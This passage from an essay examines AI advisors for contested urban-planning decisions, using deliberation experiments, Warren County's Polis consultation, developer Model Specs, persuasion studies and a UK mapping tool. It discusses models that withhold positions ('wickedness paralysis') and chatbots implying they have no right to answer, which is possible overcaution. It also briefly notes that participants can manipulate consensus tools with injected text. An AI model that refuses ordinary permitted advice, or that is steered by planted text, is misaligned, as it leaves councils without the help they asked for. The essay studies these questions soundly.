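Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, used similar tools during a war. Between April and July 2024, they worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organisations, to run separate online dialogues for Jewish Israelis, Palestinians living in the West Bank or Gaza, and Palestinians with Israeli citizenship. They then ran a joint dialogue with about 120 people.

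In each dialogue, participants answered open questions anonymously and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could vote on everything, so software estimated the missing votes. The researchers then picked out answers that appealed to all the groups, mainly by scoring each answer *s* like this:

*score*(*s*) = the lowest share of any group that agrees with *s*

Suppose that 95 per cent of a group of 100 agree with a statement, as do 40 per cent of a group of 20. Overall support is 86 per cent, but the score is 40. Under this rule, a large group cannot outvote a small one. A language model then condensed the best answers into a short list of statements. Reviewers from both sides checked the wording, and everyone voted on the final list with no AI involved.

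The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90 per cent agreement in every group, and five messages to people in the region, each with at least 84 per cent agreement. Participants ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first among the demands. During the preparation, Israeli participants had named justifying the attack of October 7th as a line that the other side must not cross. The facilitators worried that this would forbid any discussion of the attack's causes, so they settled on a distinction between justifying the attack and explaining it.

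The project by Konya and colleagues shows that an AI-supported process can produce specific joint demands among willing people during a war, which many of those involved had doubted. The participants had already chosen to work for peace, so the result gives no estimate of what most Israelis or Palestinians would accept. Konya and colleagues acknowledge both this limit and the lack of a comparison group.

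### A million votes in Kentucky

The largest municipal trial took place in Warren County, Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green. The county expects its population to grow from about 150,000 to 233,000 by 2050. In early 2025 it asked residents what the area should become. They responded on Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. Polis groups participants who vote alike and shows which statements the groups agree on and which divide them.

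*We Asked. You answered*, the public report, records 7,890 participating residents and 1,034,868 votes over 33 days. The county's elected executive, Doug Gorman, told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting might attract 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. After the vote closed, a Google tool called Sensemaker sorted the 3,940 ideas by theme in minutes, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*. Some governments now use AI to sort consultation responses in much the same way.

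About a twentieth of the county's residents took part in the exercise. News reports put participation at about a tenth, but that is a share of Bowling Green's population, and the exercise covered the whole county. The average participant cast 131 votes, on roughly 3 per cent of the ideas. People could not reply to one another on the site. The political scientist James Fishkin has argued that equality, mass participation and real deliberation are hard to achieve together, and Polis leaves out much of the deliberation.

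The county then had to turn votes into a plan. Its *Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026) sorts ideas into those the voting groups jointly supported, jointly disliked or split on. Residents wanted more affordable homes and a wider range of them, but they divided over rent regulation, mandates and taxes. They also strongly supported more sidewalks and wanted something done about traffic on Scottsville Road.

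Around a hundred volunteers in eight groups studied the results and wrote recommendations, which a consultancy combined into nine priorities in the BG 2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). The first is to tell a consistent story about the area. The priorities' summaries mention a convention centre, a sports complex and the Bourbon Trail, but not sidewalks or traffic. The volunteers may have had good reasons for their choices, and the county is preparing a separate comprehensive plan for 2027 that will draw on the votes more directly. Still, an advisor that defers to "the process" would have to decide whether that means the 7,890 voters, the hundred volunteers or the elected officials who receive the plan.

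MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) said the real test was whether the government acted on the results. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) describes a related risk in how American states govern their own AI systems, which it calls "legitimacy before protection". A government may win trust by publishing plans before anyone has a right to challenge what it does. A million votes could also build trust in a government that has no obligation to act on them.

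### Power in the room

Critics of communicative planning think it underestimates power. Bent Flyvbjerg's *Rationality and Power* (1998) followed a plan to reduce car traffic in central Aalborg, Denmark. He found that the local chamber of industry and commerce influenced the plan by dealing directly with officials, whatever happened in public debate. Even perfect facilitation of the public meeting would have done little to reduce that influence.

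Innes argues in *Consensus Building* that such critics often take their examples from cases that lacked the conditions for authentic dialogue, and that good results follow when those conditions hold. She is right that a rigged meeting is poor evidence against fair ones. But if supporters wait until a process has failed to say the conditions were missing, no failure can count against the theory. They need to state the conditions before the process starts and check them before the outcome is known.

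AI could help with some of these conditions, for example by letting junior people speak anonymously. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested this with 96 Korean participants in groups of three seniors and one junior. In one version, the AI paraphrased the junior's private messages and posted them mixed with its own. Juniors contributed more but felt less safe and less satisfied, because the seniors dismissed messages that seemed to come from a machine. The juniors did better when the AI posted only its own counterarguments, which made disagreement seem normal.

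Power also affects who turns up. Gaikwad and colleagues credit Innes with showing that consensus depends on who takes part. A tenant who works evenings will not appear in the vote, nor will a family that has already moved away because of the rent. Random selection helps include the tenant. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* reported that a national project inspired by Bowling Green chose around 2,500 people at random, five from each congressional district. Random selection does not help include the family, because someone first has to decide that former residents belong on the list.

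### Agreement that commits nobody

A process that rewards agreement may favor vague statements. The high street example could include a fourth statement: "The town should balance the needs of everyone who uses the street." The four people with strong views might each rank it second because it concedes nothing to the other side, and the fifth might rank it second to the morning compromise. The vague statement would then beat the compromise by four to one and each of the other two statements by three to two. It would win, but the council still wouldn't know whether to let cars in.

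Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour abstract statements, since people on opposite sides agree on them more easily. Their results are mixed. The demand for a ceasefire and the release of hostages was quite specific and got at least 92 per cent support in every group. But the lowest figure on either list, 84 per cent, was for a demand to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements, while a general statement about self-determination reached 96 per cent. Tessler and colleagues warned in 2026 that asking their machine for statements that thousands of people would endorse might produce short, empty ones.

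One remedy is to require every statement to name an action, its cost and who would pay it. Fewer statements would pass, but the failures would be informative. In Warren County, officials can probably learn more from the split over rent regulation than from the agreement that housing should be affordable.

Minority views can also disappear in a summary, though the evidence from the Habermas Machine is fairly reassuring. Tessler and colleagues placed every opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree" and estimated how much weight each side had in the statement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their weight rose from 0.29 in the first statements to 0.36 in the revised ones, so their criticisms had an effect. The measure works less well for people who reject the question, since they have no clear place on the line.

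Minority views could fare worse in larger groups. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in two further rounds. If 100 of the residents share an unusual view and are spread evenly, each table has one of them. Every table might reasonably leave that person's view out of its statement, and a view held by a tenth of the town would be lost in the first round. The organisers could prevent this by carrying dissenting notes forward along with the statements.

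Some critics reject consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want deliberation steered towards consensus. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe goes further. She thinks democracy needs permanent conflict between opponents who respect each other's right to disagree, as *Revitalising the political* explains in applying her work to planning. Davidoff's rival plans would therefore suit her better than a group statement. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement fairly, and people may endorse it for that reason. That is a good reply if the system writes such statements, but training it to maximise endorsement does not specifically reward them.

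*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) shows that participants can also manipulate these tools by submitting text written to redirect a consensus.

### Who chooses the process

The most serious difficulty is that people also disagree about the process. Suppose most councillors want to keep the high street open to cars, most of the town's voters prefer the morning compromise, and a random assembly of everyone who uses the street, including bus passengers from nearby villages, would close it. Whoever picks the process then also picks the result. The town could hold a referendum on which process to use, but the villagers would have no vote in it. To include them, the town would first have to decide which villages count, and no process has approved that decision either.

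The peacebuilding project's organisers had to make such decisions before anyone voted. They treated Palestinian citizens of Israel as a third side, because dividing people into Israelis and Palestinians might have marginalised them. A statement's score depended on its least supportive group, so this third group could give any statement a low score by not supporting it. The organisers' choice seems sensible, but a different one could have changed the list.

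Connelly and Richardson (2004), in *Exclusion*, argue that every practical consensus leaves out some people, issues or outcomes. They ask planners to decide openly what to leave out instead of hiding those decisions behind talk of an ideal consensus. This is good advice, and an AI advisor could follow it by reporting who had no say and what the participants could not discuss. But a planner who is open about these decisions still needs some other basis for choosing whom to leave out.

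In most towns the law stops the regress. An elected council has the authority to decide about the high street or to call a referendum, and residents can vote the councillors out. An advisor can therefore defer to the council without thinking it the best possible forum, as long as people accept its authority even when they dislike its decisions. When people dispute that authority, as the villagers do, deferring to the council means siding with the town against them.

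People can also agree on a process before they know whom it will favour. Shopkeepers and bus passengers might accept a randomly selected assembly for the next ten street disputes, since neither group can predict how all ten will turn out. They are much less likely to agree once the high street is on the agenda and a poll has shown which side is ahead, so a town that wants to use AI in its consultations would benefit from settling the rules early.

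I don't think the regress defeats this position, because the alternatives have the same problem. Somebody has to choose the measure an optimiser maximises, or decide when a map of framings is good enough. But the regress does undermine the hope that an advisor can stay neutral by deferring.

### Asking the losers

If a fair process is meant to give losers reason to accept the result, researchers should study the losers. They could randomly assign many similar local disputes to an ordinary public hearing, a process with a human facilitator, or one with an AI facilitator. They would ask people on every side, including affected people who did not take part, whether the process was fair. They would ask before the decision, after it, and again a year later.

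The case for deferring would be strong if the losers still thought well of the process after losing, and fewer of them went to court or campaigned to reverse the decision. If their opinion of the process collapsed as soon as they lost, they had been judging it by the result they expected. The researchers should also check whether each decision specified an action the council could take, since people easily accept a statement that requires no sacrifice from them.

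The regress needs its own test. Researchers could put one dispute through several processes at the same time, each designed by a different side, and repeat each process with a new group of people. If most of the processes led to similar decisions, the choice of process would matter little in practice. If the results depended on who designed the process, the town would have to defend its choice on the merits. And if two randomly chosen groups using the same process reached opposite decisions, the losers could fairly complain that chance had decided the outcome.

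## The case for giving a recommendation

Council members still have to vote, however widely they consult, and some will want to know what a competent outsider would do in their place. People who favour recommendations think an AI advisor should weigh the considerations, name a decision and give its reasons, and that the council should remain free to reject the advice.

Suppose a landowner wants to build four storeys where zoning allows three. The extra floor would make room for eight affordable flats, but it would block the winter sun from eleven neighbouring gardens. The planning committee asks an advisor for help. The advisor could list the housing shortage, the neighbours' light, the owner's property rights and the risk that other owners will ask for the same exception, but the committee probably knows all of this already. It needs help deciding how much each point should count on this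 street, which the list does not provide.

A recommendation might be to grant the exception if the owner sets the top floor back three metres, because the town gained only twelve affordable flats last year and the setback would save most of the sunlight. The committee can argue with this much more easily than with a reminder that all interests deserve consideration. One member may reply that last year was unusually bad, and another that the neighbours are housebound and value that light more than anything.

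People already give recommendations on wicked problems. In England, planning officers' reports on contested applications end by recommending approval or refusal, and councillors sometimes vote against the recommendation.

### Practical judgment

This position draws philosophical support from Aristotle's idea of practical judgment, the ability to decide well in a particular case where rules do not settle the matter. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studied the traffic plan in Aalborg, developed the idea in *Making Social Science Matter* (2001). In his view, as *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* summarises it, practical judgment depends on context, draws on experience people cannot fully put into words, involves ethics as well as technique, and takes account of power. Flyvbjerg wanted researchers to ask where a plan is leading, who gains and who loses, whether that is desirable, and what should be done.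 A list of considerations can help with the first two questions, but it doesn't answer the last two.

Donald Schön's *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) gives a different reason to recommend something. Schön described an architecture student who could not fit her design for a school onto a sloping site. Her teacher drew a layout across the slope, knowing it was somewhat arbitrary, looked at its effect on the site, and adjusted it. Schön concluded that professionals often come to understand a problem by trying a move and seeing what happens. This agrees with Rittel and Webber's view that finding the problem and finding the solution are the same process.

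If Schön is right, even a wrong recommendation can be useful. When the advisor proposes the setback, the neighbours may reply that the shade bothers them less than the cars eight more households would park on the street, a concern nobody had mentioned while the committee was discussing principles.

*Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* doubts that language models can work in Schön's way, since they generate text from training data and take no part in the situation. This limitation depends partly on how people use the models, because a planner can report the neighbours' reply and ask for a revised proposal. But a planner with thirty years in the same town has also seen what happened after earlier exceptions, experience that a model usually lacks.

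### Urban Planning Bench

Researchers at Tongji and Peking universities built Urban Planning Bench to test how much of a planner's reasoning language models can reproduce. It has 405 scenarios, in Chinese and American versions. The researchers drew on preparation materials for the American planners' certificate, 2,150 questions from the Chinese licensing examination, and university courses. The scenarios cover planning principles, links with other disciplines, governance, and planning practice. Each of these four areas has five levels, which the researchers adapted from a standard classification of learning goals.

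| Level | Typical task | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Pick the one correct statement | 89.6 |
| Understand | Pick every correct statement | 55.3 |
| Apply | Solve a problem in a described situation | 76.2 |
| Analyze | Decide whether a claim is true | 81.8 |
| Evaluate | Supply the technical term for a description | 37.9 |

A language model graded the answers at the first three levels, and a panel of five planning academics and practitioners assessed those at the other two. To check the automatic grader, the researchers compared its scores with the panel's on 60 scenarios. The rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 means both put the answers in the same order. The researchers had tried nine prompts for the grader, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.67, so the figure for the best one may slightly overstate the agreement.

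The paper tested 25 models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 came first with a composite score of about 84 per cent, and the smallest Qwen2.5 model, from Alibaba, came last with 39. Average scores in the four areas of knowledge ranged from 65.6 per cent for planning practice to 69.3 for links with other disciplines. The paper interprets this as a decline from technical knowledge to practical judgment. The numbers don't support that well, because the gap is under four points and governance, which the paper counts among the areas that need practical judgment, came second.

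The researchers also read the answers and identified four kinds of failure. Models invented regulations, confused related concepts and lacked the practical sense of an experienced planner. The fourth failure, "wickedness paralysis", matters most here. In a case that set affordable housing against preserving a neighbourhood, the models typically listed community character, housing supply, equity, property rights and precedent, then concluded with something like "the decision should balance all stakeholder interests". The researchers think a professional planner would have taken a position and accepted responsibility for it.

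Many people who have asked a chatbot about politics will recognise this behaviour, but there is little evidence for it. The paper does not report how often it occurred, and the example answers in its appendix illustrate other failures. Of the 25 models tested, 22 were open-weight with at most 32 billion parameters, and the other three were cheap versions of commercial models. The researchers acknowledge that leading models would probably score higher, and much stronger models have appeared since.

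The scores do not show whether a model can give good advice. The paper describes "Evaluate" as the level that tests judgment, but a typical question at that level describes a city with several loosely connected centres and asks for the term "multiple nuclei model". A planner could give excellent advice about the fourth storey without remembering that term, and knowing every term would not be enough for a model to do the same.

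The paper criticises models for failing to take a position on values, but it also tells planners that leaving such judgments to AI carries an unacceptable professional risk. If the risk is unacceptable, a model that declines to decide the zoning case may be behaving as it should. The researchers attribute the models' paralysis to training that rewards balanced and uncontroversial answers, which suggests it could be a matter of policy as much as ability.

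### What developers ask for

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the version in OpenAI (2025), they should answer most moral questions "without taking a stance", but still state plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. A sample answer about higher taxes on the wealthy gives the arguments on each side and ends by explaining that the decision involves balancing revenue, economic effects and society's values. Urban Planning Bench would probably class that ending as wickedness paralysis, but OpenAI presents it as good behaviour.

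The same document shows that the models can take a side. If a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, the approved reply to a question about the policy begins with "No". The model will also argue that cities should limit buildings to three storeys if a user asks it to. A council could therefore instruct its advisor to make recommendations. But OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know when a developer has changed the default. A company that sells planning software could set its advisor to favour growth, and a councillor might see only a confident recommendation to approve the flats.

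OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction should override objectivity, so that any change of viewpoint stays visible. OpenAI also did not want to train models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as guidance for models that need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. One of its five core values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Objectivity remains a strong default. According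 to 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what they would like.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. A question about a zoning exception is one such difficult case. Like the question about taxes, it involves contested values, but it is also an ordinary request for professional advice.

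Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, starts from a similar default. It compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who has to serve people with opposing politics, and says Claude should give balanced information and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. If asked for its opinion, Claude may decline to give it while admitting that it has one. In one of OpenAI's approved answers, by contrast, the model replies that it has no opinion. The constitution also counts it as dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. Fortune (2025) had earlier reported that Anthropic told Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, and to describe opposing views well enough to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", meaning that people who hold those views would accept the description.

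The comparison with civil servants is helpful because they routinely advise ministers which option to choose, although they avoid taking sides in public. An AI advisor could do the same by giving the planning committee a recommendation and giving a resident who asks the same question a neutral explanation. Residents might reasonably object unless the committee published the advice.

Models also don't always follow their written rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the version of the Model Spec then in force. Compliance ranged from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, and the newest model tested, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reached 87 per cent. They warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the test does not weight prompts by importance or by how often people make similar requests.

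### Fast and cheap answers

Peter Levine, a professor of citizenship and public affairs at Tufts University, thinks AI systems could answer wicked problems and worries about what would follow. *Will AI Solve Our Wicked Problems?* (Levine, 2026) compares AI to a social institution. A labour market turns vast numbers of separate decisions into wages. Economists' models of the costs of climate change combine thousands of studies, far more than any one person could understand. A language model similarly takes in huge amounts of human writing and produces new text according to rules.

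Institutions such as law and democracy already deal with disagreements about values, so Levine sees no reason in principle why AI could not. He asked ChatGPT and Claude whether AI could resolve wicked problems, and both gave answers implying that it had no right to. Levine attributes such refusals to AI companies' choices so far. He fears that AI will start to give answers and that people will accept them because they are instant, cheap and not clearly worse than their own. People would then lose many decision-making jobs, along with the value of making decisions for themselves.

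The comparison explains why a model might make a sensible proposal about the fourth storey. It is less helpful about authority, because the neighbours cannot vote a model out or appeal against its training. Levine suspects that AI's rules are worse than those of law, democracy or science, though he admits to a bias.

Defenders of recommendations can answer that the council still makes the decision and that the neighbours can challenge the council. That depends on councillors being willing to overrule the advisor. A committee with forty applications to get through in an evening may find it easier to accept the advisor's recommendations.

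### How far advice moves people

Several experiments suggest that people follow a model's opinion more readily than they realise. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) used the dilemma of whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for the sacrifice on some occasions and against it on others. Each participant read one of these arguments, and participants' judgments tended to follow it. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference. About 80 per cent thought they would have reached the same judgment without it.

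A second experiment resembles a council's work more closely. Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked about 300 American Democrats and Republicans to play a mayor dividing money among public safety, schools, veterans and welfare. Participants discussed the budget with a model that the researchers had given a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none. People who talked to a slanted model moved their budgets toward its slant, even when that slant ran against their own party.

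Advice is supposed to change minds, so influence alone is not an objection. But these participants followed the advice whichever option it recommended. If a committee would approve the fourth storey when advised to and refuse it when advised not to, the advisor has in effect made the decision. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a much larger study, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

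These results may overstate the danger for a real committee. The participants did not answer to voters or have colleagues who might disagree with them. The studies of chatbots arguing for a side also did not compare an open recommendation with a neutral-looking list, which can steer people too, but less openly than the words "grant the exception".

### Answering for mistakes

A planner who gives bad advice can lose a job, a reputation or a professional certificate, and may face a lawsuit. None of these things can happen to an AI system. Its developer or the council could pay damages, but money does not fully replace personal responsibility. A planner is probably also more careful because they might meet angry residents in the supermarket.

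A council can reduce this problem by requiring a named officer to sign every recommendation and defend it in public. This works only if the officer has time to check the reasoning. Otherwise, the officer will be blamed for bad advice without having been able to improve it.

Relying on one model in many places creates a separate risk. Suppose a planner wrongly recommends building on a flood plain in one case out of ten. If a hundred towns each face such a case and employ separate planners, about ten will get bad advice. If they all instead use one model that errs just as often but gives every town the same answer, there is a one in ten chance that they all get bad advice; otherwise, none do. The average number of mistakes is the same, but when the model is wrong, no town has done anything different for the others to learn from.

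Something similar has happened without AI. Donald Shoup showed in *The High Cost of Free Parking* (2005) that American cities had copied minimum parking requirements from one another and from engineering manuals, whose figures often came from a few suburban sites where parking was free. The rules spread across the country before many planners questioned them. Towns that use AI would not all get the same advice, since they would supply different facts and might choose different models. But different facts would not help much against a shared error in how the model weighed them.

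### If you put housing first

A compromise is to make the recommendation conditional, as in "if you put X first, choose Y". The committee supplies the values, and the advisor works out what follows from them. This should also satisfy the developers' rules, because a committee that states its priority has explicitly chosen a viewpoint.

In the simplest version, the advisor tells the committee to grant the exception if it cares more about eight affordable flats than about winter sun in eleven gardens, and otherwise to refuse. This advice is clear but nearly useless, because it only restates the choice the committee already knew it had to make.

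A conditional recommendation is more helpful when the decision does not follow obviously from the priority. Suppose the advisor finds that owners across the district would pay more for land if they expected such exceptions, which would make affordable homes harder to build. It also estimates that allowing four storeys everywhere, with a quota of affordable flats, would produce sixty of them within five years. Its advice could then be:

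- If you put affordable housing first, refuse this exception and change the rule for the whole district.
- If you put homes this year first, grant the exception with the setback.
- If you put the neighbours' light first, refuse the exception and keep the present limit.

The first line would surprise a councillor who had assumed that caring about housing meant approving the flats. It also contains a prediction that could be wrong, so the advisor should give its evidence for the sixty flats. The advisor should not turn the prediction into another condition, such as "if you believe that a quota would work", because whether the quota would work is a question of fact, and the committee is paying for an estimate.

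Few committees pursue their top priority regardless of the consequences. A member who cares most about housing may still refuse to leave the neighbours in permanent shade. The advisor can therefore say what would change its advice, for example if the building blocked the sun all year instead of only in winter. When every plausible priority leads to the same decision, the advisor should recommend it without conditions.

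A harder problem is that councillors may pick the decision they wanted and then claim the matching priority. The committee could prevent this by agreeing on its priorities before it sees the advice, but people often learn what they care about by looking at real options, as Schön's teacher did. Another is that the conditions, like any list, can miss a framing. A tenant who thinks the real issue is the landowner's profit will not find her view in any of the three lines.

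Supporters of a full recommendation will add that the committee asked for help because it did not know what to put first. The advisor could look for an answer in commitments the council has already made. If the town's adopted plan gives affordable housing priority over existing building heights, the advisor can recommend on that basis and cite the passage. This gives the recommendation some democratic authority without relying on the advisor's own values. But many plans promise both more homes and unchanged neighbourhoods, in which case the advisor should point out the contradiction. If the committee still wants to know which way the advisor leans, the advisor can answer and identify the value judgment that decided its answer.

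### Recommendations with planted errors

Researchers could settle the question about paralysis quickly. They could give current models several hundred real zoning disputes, once without instructions and once with an instruction to recommend a decision, and count how often each model recommends one. Experienced planners could then judge these recommendations alongside those of human planning officers, without knowing which were which. If the models recommended decisions only when told to, paralysis would be a default that a council can change. If they recommended decisions but the planners found the advice naive, the problem would be the models' judgment.

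To investigate the dispute over influence, researchers would need real councillors to work on fictional cases. Some committees would receive a list of considerations, some a recommendation and some a conditional recommendation. In half the cases, the researchers would plant a serious error in the material, such as counting the same eight flats twice. They would record how often committees noticed the error, and afterwards ask members to defend their decision without looking at the advice.

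If committees accepted sound and faulty recommendations about equally often, Levine's fear would be justified and councils should not ask for recommendations. If committees caught more errors when the advisor took a position than when it gave them a list, the recommendation would have improved their own judgment, which is the best argument for making one. The researchers should run some sessions with a full evening's agenda, because a committee that checks its first case carefully may accept the advice on its fortieth without checking it.

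## Can a wicked problem be split into parts with right answers?

Supporters of the four positions on AI advice would have much less to disagree about if most of a wicked problem were tame, meaning that it consisted of questions with right answers. A council could let an AI system optimise the tame parts, and would need rival framings, public hearings or recommendations only for the few questions that people dispute. But if nobody can separate the two, a council that automates the supposedly tame parts will settle some of the dispute without noticing.

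### Designing a house in pieces

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, made the classic case for splitting problems into parts in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He was writing about much the same difficulty as Rittel and Webber, whose paper came out the same year, though he was not replying to them. Simon called a problem well structured if, among other things, the solver has a definite test for a solution and can describe every state of the problem and every permitted move. Few real problems meet this standard. Even chess falls short in practice, because no player can examine every possible continuation.

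Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client supplies a budget and some loose wishes, but not nearly a full specification. The architect knows from other houses what has to be decided, such as the floor plan, the structure and the heating, and breaks each of these into smaller problems until reaching one with an answer, such as how large a boiler the house needs. The client may then see the drawings and remember another wish, which the architect adds. At any moment the architect is usually working on a well-structured problem, although the design as a whole stays ill structured.

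Simon, Rittel and Webber all thought that structuring a problem takes more effort than solving it afterwards. Unlike the other two, Simon saw no reason why a machine with a large memory and a good way to search it could not do the structuring too.

He also warned that someone who works on one piece at a time can forget how the pieces affect each other. Suppose a council has to place an estate and a school, each in the north or the south of the town. The estate would cost £10 million in the north and £12 million in the south. The school would cost £6 million in the north and £5 million in the south. Two departments working separately would put the estate in the north and the school in the south, for £15 million. The council would then need to spend £4 million on school buses, bringing the total to £19 million, when building both in the north would have cost £16 million. The council could avoid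 this by including the buses in the calculation, and computers are far better at this than they were in 1973.

### Degrees of wickedness

Some critics think Rittel and Webber were too pessimistic about such methods. In *The wicked, wicked problems*, the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Joe Roussos object that Rittel and Webber's 1973 paper contrasted social problems with a simplified picture of engineering, which the pair mistook for science. Arrhenius and Roussos add that social scientists have since learned a good deal about which policies work. They cite Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, who shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for field experiments on relieving poverty.

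Poverty was one of Rittel and Webber's own examples, and the prize committee praised the winners for dividing it into smaller, more manageable questions. In Indian schools, for instance, Duflo and Banerjee found that extra teaching for children who had fallen behind raised their test scores. Splitting the problem worked well here. The researchers did not have to settle what poverty is, and their result is useful to people who disagree about that. But it doesn't determine how much a government should spend on schools rather than clinics.

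Arrhenius and Roussos point out that natural scientists also face ill-defined problems. Climate modellers disagree about how much the planet will eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubles, and their answers have large political consequences. Their correction is fair, but it makes splitting a wicked problem into parts with right answers look harder. If a technical question can itself have wicked features, a council cannot assume that scientists will give an answer everyone accepts.

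Their other objection is that the ten properties are so vague that they fit every social problem or almost none, depending on how broadly one reads them. Other critics respond by treating wickedness as a matter of degree. Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe, in *Problematizing 'wickedness'* (2019), would rather discuss how structured a problem is and how far apart the parties are politically. John Alford and Brian Head, in *Wicked and Less Wicked Problems* (2017), grade problems by how clear the problem and its solution are and how much the people involved share knowledge and interests.

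The sorting by causes and aims that Pérez-Ortiz proposed in June 2026 is simpler and has AI in mind. It gives four categories, to which the table adds examples from planning:

| Category | Causes understood? | Aims agreed? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tame | Yes | Yes | Checking that a drawing is to scale |
| Value-contested | Yes | No | Felling an old tree for a bus lane |
| Knowledge-deficient | No | Yes | Stopping floods of unknown origin |
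| Fully wicked | No | No | Making homes affordable |

Ordinary AI methods are adequate for tame problems. Grading problems is more useful than giving them a single label because a council can see from the grade what kind of help it lacks. But the grade depends on how someone states the problem, so an official can lower it by asking a narrower question. "How can we process loft conversions faster?" looks tame, while "Why can't people here afford a home?" looks fully wicked.

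### A right answer to a chosen question

Many English councils use a 45-degree rule to judge whether an extension would take too much of a neighbour's light. A planning officer draws a line on the plan from the middle of the neighbour's nearest window, at 45 degrees to the wall, and checks whether the extension crosses it. If the middle of the window is two metres from the boundary, the line reaches the boundary two metres out from the house. An extension built along the boundary therefore passes if it is two metres deep and fails if it is three, and a computer can check this without error.

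The result is the same for everyone, whatever they think of the extension, but it matters more to some people than to others. The applicant may want the third metre for a bedroom that her disabled father can reach without stairs. The neighbour may care less about the window than about the vegetable bed beside it, which the rule ignores. Somebody also chose the 45-degree angle, and a different one would have protected some neighbours and disappointed some applicants.

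Many of the parts can therefore have right answers even if, as Rittel and Webber claim, the information a planner needs depends on the solution in mind. The framing determines which parts people work on and how much the answers matter. In the example of the estate and the school, a parent might object that children on the new estate would never meet children from the rest of the town. A better model would include the missing cost of the buses, but it wouldn't settle this objection, because the parent thinks the council has misunderstood what a school is for.

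Solving one part can also change the others. Pérez-Ortiz reports estimates that self-driving technology cuts a vehicle's operating emissions by 21 per cent on average. But easier travel encourages people to travel more, and over its whole life a self-driving electric car may cause about 8 per cent more emissions than an ordinary electric one. A modeller can and should include the extra journeys, but somebody still has to decide what else to include, such as where people choose to live once commuting is easy.

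Rittel and Webber warned that computerising an administrative process can entrench it. Their warning is relevant to England, which is now computerising much of its planning system.

### Old maps

Extract is a tool that turns old planning documents into digital records. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a team in the British government, built it with the housing ministry, using Google's Gemini model. It handles documents that protect trees, documents that define conservation areas, and Article 4 Directions, which withdraw the usual right to make certain changes to a building without applying for permission. According to i.AI's *Extract evaluation*, England has between 190,000 and 240,000 of these documents, and the national planning data website has records for at most a quarter of them.

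An officer uploads a scan. Extract reads the text and dates, finds the map, and matches it to a modern map using place names, roads and buildings. It then traces the protected trees or the boundary and converts them to coordinates. The officer checks each element against the original, corrects it and exports the record. A draft takes about two minutes, while making a whole record by hand takes between fifteen minutes and two hours.

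This looks like the tame part of planning, and i.AI could test it as one. It compared Extract's output with 413 records that people had made. For an area, a good draft had to overlap the existing record by at least 80 per cent, where

*overlap* = area inside both boundaries ÷ area inside either boundary

A square field 100 metres wide could be 11 metres out of place and still pass, since 89 ÷ 111 is just over 0.80. An error that size could put a house on the wrong side of the line. For tree orders, at least 80 per cent of the trees and groups had to be close to the right place.

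| Document | Drafts expected to pass |
|---|---|
| Conservation area | 81–89% |
| Tree preservation order | 58–72% |
| Article 4 Direction | 40–58% |

These figures are lower than some early ones. MHCLG Digital's *Extract* (2025) reported that 90 per cent of traced boundaries reached the 80 per cent mark, but this was on a small set of documents that the team used while building the tool, so the later test is a better guide. In that test, i.AI also ran every document three times. Extract produced a good draft every time for 64 per cent of them, a poor one every time for 22 per cent, and a mixture for the rest. It did better than people on some details, such as the dates of tree orders. It gave the correct date for 93 per cent of orders, while the existing records had it for only 66 per cent, mostly because people had left the field blank.

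The evaluation concludes that Extract is unsuitable without human review and would cut the total time by 40 to 55 per cent. i.AI has low confidence in the time estimate because it is based on a few users working under test conditions. Early use is encouraging but provides little evidence of accuracy. In MHCLG Digital's *Extract is here* (2026), a planner from Stoke-on-Trent describes the results as 100 per cent accurate but says his sample was small.

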